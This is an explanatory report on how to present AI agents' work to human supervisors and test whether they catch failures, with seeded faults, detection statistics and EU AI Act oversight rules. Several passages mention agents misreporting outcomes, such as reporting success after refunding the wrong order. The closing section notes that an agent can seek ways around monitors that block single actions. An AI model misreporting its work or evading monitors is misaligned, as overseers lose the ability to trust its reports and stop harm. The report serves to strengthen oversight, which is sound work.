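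Code review shows signs of the same fatigue. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed code changes on public projects. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of people's reviews to the last. The agents' code may have improved during that time, in which case more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

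Badly designed approval requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and people's files. In 31 of them, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, users had switched to approving everything automatically, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

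Approval requests should therefore be rarer and more informative. "Delete 214 files, including 30 with no backup" is much easier to judge than the command itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends showing whether an action can be reversed. It also warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a user approves the same kind of command 20 times out of fatigue and the system then stops asking, it has treated those approvals as permanent permission.

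Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked fewer overreaching actions than either user approval of each action or review by a model. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions that took place.

### Comparing ways to present an agent's work

A supervisor can check the result against a list of requirements and assumptions. Such a list did best in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, and it would suit the aquarium task, where the agent estimated a price and usually assumed that the family did not live in Washington State. The requirements should come from the task before the agent starts, because an agent that overlooks a requirement during the work may also leave it off the list. Assumptions are harder to list in advance because many arise only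 as the agent works. The researchers wrote all their lists by hand, so it is unclear how good an agent's own lists would be.

Linking each claim to evidence is most useful when the evidence comes from outside the agent's account. In the pizza task, linking "three items in the cart" to the agent's own log would have supported the error, but linking it to the cart in the browser would have exposed it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking a claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and marking the claim if there was no such action. "All tests pass" would then link to the test run and its output. A simple rule can detect a missing test run, so this check doesn't have to depend on a lenient AI judge. The display should also show which requirements the tests covered, because the silent defects in the coding experiment passed every check on the screen.

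Participants in the browser studies also wanted to know what the agent had not found. One preferred the specification design because the other two suggested more confidence than the agent's work justified. A useful list of these gaps would show whether the agent looked and found nothing, never looked, or found evidence against its answer. The display can build part of this list without relying on the agent to report gaps, by including every requirement that has no linked evidence. None of these studies tested such a list by itself, so the case for it rests mainly on participants' requests.

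Because traces are long, VibeTrace and the final interface by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues both start with an overview and let the user open individual steps. This saves time, but people who find the overview reasonable may never open a step. The display could therefore open a few automatically, such as irreversible actions, departures from the plan and steps marked as uncertain.

These designs work better together. For the online shop's refund agent, the usual summary might be "I refunded $80 for the damaged lamp and resolved the ticket." A display that combines the designs could show this instead:

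| Requirement | Evidence from outside the agent | State |
|---|---|---|
| Refund the right order | The order number matches the customer's message | Met |
| Pay $80 once | The billing system shows one $80 refund | Met |
| The customer asked within the return period | The delivery service has no delivery date | Unknown |
| The lamp arrived damaged | The customer sent a photo, but the agent never opened it | Not checked |

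Below the table, the display would list the agent's assumption that the customer wanted a refund rather than a replacement. Selecting a row in the table would open the order, billing record or photo. The supervisor could open the photo in a few seconds and look up the delivery date elsewhere. The display should not mark the refund as complete until someone settles both questions.

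## Testing whether people notice failures on the display

Only a test can show whether marking the photo of the damaged lamp "Not checked" leads supervisors to open it. The most direct test uses seeded faults, which are failures a tester inserts to see whether the supervisor notices them. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that their organization, Apollo Research, has seeded failures into AI agents' records to measure what automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. They know of no published test of the people who work behind those monitors.

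### Running the test

The first step is to list the failures that a supervisor must notice and to set a deadline for each, based on when the harm becomes hard to undo. For the online shop's refund agents, part of the list might look like this:

| Failure | How to seed it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Silent: an agent refunds the wrong order and reports success | Add a finished run with this error, using test accounts | 2 hours |
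| Slow: the success rate falls by half a point a week | Replay old results on a copy of the display, with errors added | 4 weeks of data |
| Simultaneous: the payment service fails while one agent refunds the wrong orders | Simulate the outage for test accounts and hide the bad agent among the others | 10 minutes |
| The monitor stops | Disconnect it from a group of test agents | 10 minutes |

The next step is to build realistic faults, preferably from past incidents and near misses. The silent ones should pass every automatic check on the display. Results can vary widely with the choice of fault. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the silent defect 75% of the time in one task and 8% in another. A tester who used only the first kind would have missed the much lower rate, so the results for each type of fault should be listed separately.

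The tester then runs the faults during normal work. Staff should know that tests happen but not when, because people who expect a test pay more attention. Someone who has the list of seeded faults should be ready to end a test, and should postpone it if a real incident begins. Once the supervisor has responded, the tester should tell them that the fault was seeded, so they don't waste time looking for its cause.

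The last step is to record the results. Detection rate alone is misleading, because a supervisor who stops every run catches every fault. The tester also needs the time to detection and the number of false interventions, in which the supervisor stops or changes a run that was fine. Here is an invented comparison of two displays:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults noticed, of 60 | 36 | 48 |
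| Median time to notice, counting misses as slowest | 14 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Normal runs stopped, of 600 | 12 | 90 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.3 | 1.9 |

With the new display, supervisors found more faults and found them faster, but they also stopped 15% of normal runs instead of 2%. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell faulty runs from normal ones, fell, so the display mostly made them more suspicious. That could still be worthwhile if missing a fault has very serious consequences, but a manager who saw only the first two rows would think the display had made faults easier to see.

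Supervisors should also rate their confidence in each run they clear, so the tester can compare the ratings with what the runs contained. In the coding experiment, confidence ratings were nearly useless for this purpose, but participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more useful. These averaged 4.14 out of 5 on tasks where participants caught the silent defect and 3.49 where they missed it. They were more informative about changes in one person's behavior than about differences between people.

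### Testing the whole path

Testers should insert a seeded fault where a real one would occur. Suppose an automated monitor flags 90% of faulty runs and reviewers recognize 60% of the faults they are shown. Testing each step separately would produce those two figures, but reviewers would recognize only 54% of all faults, and fewer if they don't have time to open every flagged run. At Anthropic, according to Pistillo and colleagues, monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent records a week, and people review about 50 of them after automated filtering and summarizing. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summarizing and human review steps.

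The test should also measure the time until someone has stopped the harm. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A test that stopped timing when the reviewer opened the record would have recorded 18 minutes.

Seeded faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so the tester should compare how often reviewers catch each kind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people discovered each real defect during review, after review or only once the work was in use. Reviewers might catch 90% of seeded faults but only 24 of the last 40 known real ones, or 60%, with the other 16 found after review. The true rate for real faults is lower still if some were never found.

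### Why asking supervisors is not enough

Asking supervisors which display they prefer, or giving them a usability questionnaire, is much cheaper than testing whether they notice failures. The answers help find confusing labels and awkward menus. Preferences also matter because a supervisor who hates a display may stop using it properly. But supervisors can't report faults they didn't notice, so their answers leave out the cases where the display did worst.

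The workshops by Faas and colleagues, in which people checked an AI system's grading, illustrate the difference. Participants discussed what they needed and made paper mockups of their ideal display. One approach they liked was to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This may well keep people motivated, which was part of what the researchers wanted to learn, but there is no reason to expect the AI's errors to be in those tests.

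Users may even prefer displays that make them less likely to notice failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites initial evidence that users like systems less when the design reduces their overreliance. A display that makes someone open a photo before approving a refund will probably score worse on ease of use than one with a large green approval button.

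Body sensors are not a good substitute either. Dissanayake and colleagues found that heart and breathing measures did not distinguish defects people caught from defects they missed. Some eye movement measures seemed to, but the pattern disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person's caught defects with that same person's missed ones.

### Freezing the simulation

Testers cannot tell from the detection rate why a supervisor missed a fault. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which dates from the late 1980s, can help them find out. The tester runs a simulation, freezes it at an unpredictable moment and blanks the screens. The supervisor then answers questions about the situation, and the tester compares the answers with the simulator's record before resuming.

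The questions cover all three levels of situation awareness. In the Manhattan power room, a technician would probably have answered "What is the output voltage?" correctly but gotten "What is supplying it?" or "How long can that continue?" wrong. The designer would have learned from these answers that larger digits on the voltmeter would not help.

SAGAT's drawbacks are that it needs a simulator and that operators may learn from its questions what to look at next time. It also relies on memory, so an operator who knows where to look something up may still answer incorrectly. And a person can understand a situation and still fail to act, so SAGAT works best alongside a count of detected faults.

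### Validating a nuclear control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a guide called NUREG-0711 to review human factors in control room design. Reviewers first verify that the displays and controls operators need are present and follow design guidelines. In the next stage, called integrated system validation, operating crews work through scenarios on a simulator that closely reproduces the finished control room. The scenarios include accidents, failed instruments and situations known to be difficult.

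Two of its rules would suit any display test. The crews should represent the people who will do the job, and should not come from the design team. The testers should also decide in advance which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help explain the results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to dismiss a failed measure as unimportant after seeing the result.

Simulator tests suit failures that are too dangerous to introduce in a working plant. But crews in a simulator expect trouble, and simulator time is expensive, so tests usually include few crews. If six crews each face a scenario once and all handle it, the true failure rate among crews could still be as high as about 39%, at 95% confidence.

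### False weapons in real baggage scans

Airport security comes closest to testing people during normal work. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, a method known as threat image projection. After the screener marks the bag as suspicious or lets it pass, the system reveals that the weapon was artificial and records the hit or miss for that screener. Pistillo and colleagues also cite US clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

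Projected images test whether the screener recognizes a weapon on the screen, but not whether a colleague would find it when searching the bag. The images also have to look real, because screeners who can recognize an artificial image by its edges or brightness will score well without getting better at finding weapons.

Mitchell and colleagues propose the same method for AI agents and call the planted errors "canaries". A supervisor who misses one could be given a break, moved to another task or retrained. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge staff. If supervisors expect that, they will put their effort into spotting tests. It is safer to use the results mainly to judge the display, the workload and the training.

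### Rare faults and how often to seed them

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported an experiment in which volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

In a study published in 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe tested whether radiologists in a working breast cancer clinic miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal flow of mammograms, few of which show cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. A laboratory test in which faults are common could therefore make a display look more than twice as safe as it is.

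The size of the effect depends on the task. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that misses became much less common when people could correct their last answer, so some laboratory misses may come from hasty key presses. All these experiments also used images, and reading an agent's log is a different task. Still, participants in the coding experiment failed to fix most of the silent defects, even though faults were far more common there than they will be for most supervisors.

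People miss more faults when faults are rare, and frequent seeding counteracts this by making them more common. If a supervisor reviews 200 runs a day and one run in 1,000 has a serious fault, the supervisor will encounter a real fault about once every five days. Adding two seeded faults a day raises the share of faulty runs from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses in later periods when targets were rare. Much of the benefit probably comes from people needing less evidence to report a target, since rarity mainly makes them more reluctant to report one. Supervisors may therefore also intervene more often when nothing is wrong.

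Seeding faults to test detection also changes the working conditions, because faults appear more often. If the team stops seeding after a successful test, faults become 11 times rarer and the measured detection rate may no longer apply. The team should either keep seeding at the same rate, as airports do, or repeat the test at a much lower rate.

Seeding too many faults makes it natural for supervisors to assume that the next one is a test. At two a day, tests make up ten out of every 11 faults they see. Supervisors therefore need a firm rule to treat every fault as real until the system identifies it as a test. Two tests a day also take up 20 minutes of a supervisor's time if each takes ten minutes to handle.

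### How many seeded faults are enough

Suppose the shop can tolerate missing 5% of serious faults. If the true miss rate is p and faults are independent, the chance of finding all n seeded faults is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A team that misses 5% of failures has a 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, chance of noticing all 59 in a test, and a team that misses more has a smaller chance. If a team does notice all 59, the result therefore supports a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, noticing all of 30 failures supports only a miss rate below about 10%, and supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 failures without a miss. When a team misses none of n failures, the upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/n.

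A test that allows no misses is hard on good teams. The table shows how many faults are needed to support a miss rate below 5%, and how often a team with a true miss rate of 1% would pass:

| Misses allowed | Seeded faults needed | Chance that the good team passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The team has to choose the number of faults and allowed misses before the test. If it plans for 59 faults, someone misses one, and the team then extends the test to 93, it has given itself a second chance to pass, so the confidence is no longer 95%.

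The 59 faults must also resemble the ones that matter. If all 59 are duplicate refunds shown to one excellent supervisor, the shop won't learn whether people notice slow drift, and it will learn little about the night shift. To support a 5% limit separately for six types of fault, the shop would need 354 faults, which would take about 18 working days at two a day for each of ten supervisors. Slow faults would take longer because each one plays out over weeks. A team can replay them faster on a copy of the display, but will probably have to settle for a weaker claim.

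The result also goes out of date. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps memories between runs is no longer quite the system tested last week, even if nobody has updated it. The test is worth repeating after a new model, a redesigned display or a large change of staff, and at fixed intervals otherwise.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule. Providers must design these systems, including their interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article also lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not prescribe any tests, but the methods above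 would fit:

| What overseers must be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Detection rate and time for seeded faults |
| Stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output | Share of seeded wrong outputs they accept, and their confidence in them |
| Interpret its output correctly | SAGAT questions |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Share of seeded wrong decisions they reverse |
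| Stop it in a safe state | Time from noticing a fault to a safe stop |

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm only 4% of them. The rate may be higher in practice because both people see the same output. Gaube and colleagues worked through an example from hiring and found that two overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other.

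It is unclear how regulators will judge compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with experiments on whether overseers detect errors. An auditor can quickly tick "There is a stop button" or "The overseer has had training", but a system could satisfy the whole list while its overseers miss most faults. Experiments provide real evidence, but they need expertise and money, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest using experiments where a checklist leaves doubt, and a checklist should almost always leave doubt about whether overseers detect faults.

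None of this is binding yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of them, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The amended *Article 113* confirms that these dates cover the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

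The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14. But the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements, including the one on oversight, for some products where other EU safety law gives at least equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify which.

### The objection that human monitoring cannot work

Some critics doubt that any display can make human oversight reliable. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to do what most of them require. Green thinks the policies also do harm, because a nominal overseer makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails.

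Mitchell and colleagues add that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them, which extends Bainbridge's ironies of automation. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired supervisors approve whatever reads well, developers treat the approvals as a sign of quality, and training on those approvals produces agents whose work is even easier to approve without thinking. A better display wouldn't break this loop, and a display tuned for quick approvals could strengthen it.

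The evidence for a general decline is fairly thin. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and on a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, which is a very different task from supervising agents. The feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The objection doesn't depend on long-term decline, though, because the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had not spent years losing their skills.

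Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies for poor oversight, including breaks and rotation. Rotation has some support from vigilance research, in which a half-hour break could restore detection. Rotating supervisors to the same task without AI also gives them the hands-on practice that Bainbridge recommended. But rotation won't help with faults that supervisors miss even when they are fresh.

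Another option is to slow supervisors down deliberately, for example by having them record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or verify a specific fact before approving a high-stakes action. These steps take time and can themselves cause approval fatigue, so they belong on the few actions that are hard to undo.

Automatic safe stops depend less on human attention. The shop's system could hold any second refund on the same order until a person releases it, so a distracted supervisor would delay the refund rather than lose the shop money. The OpenAI run continued for two and a half hours after a person began to review it, which is a good argument for such stops. But they need a safe state to stop in, so they suit a refund queue better than an aircraft in flight, which has no such state. Pistillo and colleagues note that an agent can look for a way around monitors that block single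 actions, so repeated blocks should pause the whole run.

These remedies may still not be enough, so the team should test supervisors with seeded faults. If supervisors fail the test after the team has improved the display and reduced the workload, the organization should stop counting them as a safeguard. It could limit the agents to actions it can reverse, or rely on an automatic check that has passed the same test. If neither makes the risk acceptable, it should not deploy the system. Green similarly proposes requiring government agencies to show evidence that people can do the oversight before adopting an algorithm that depends on it.
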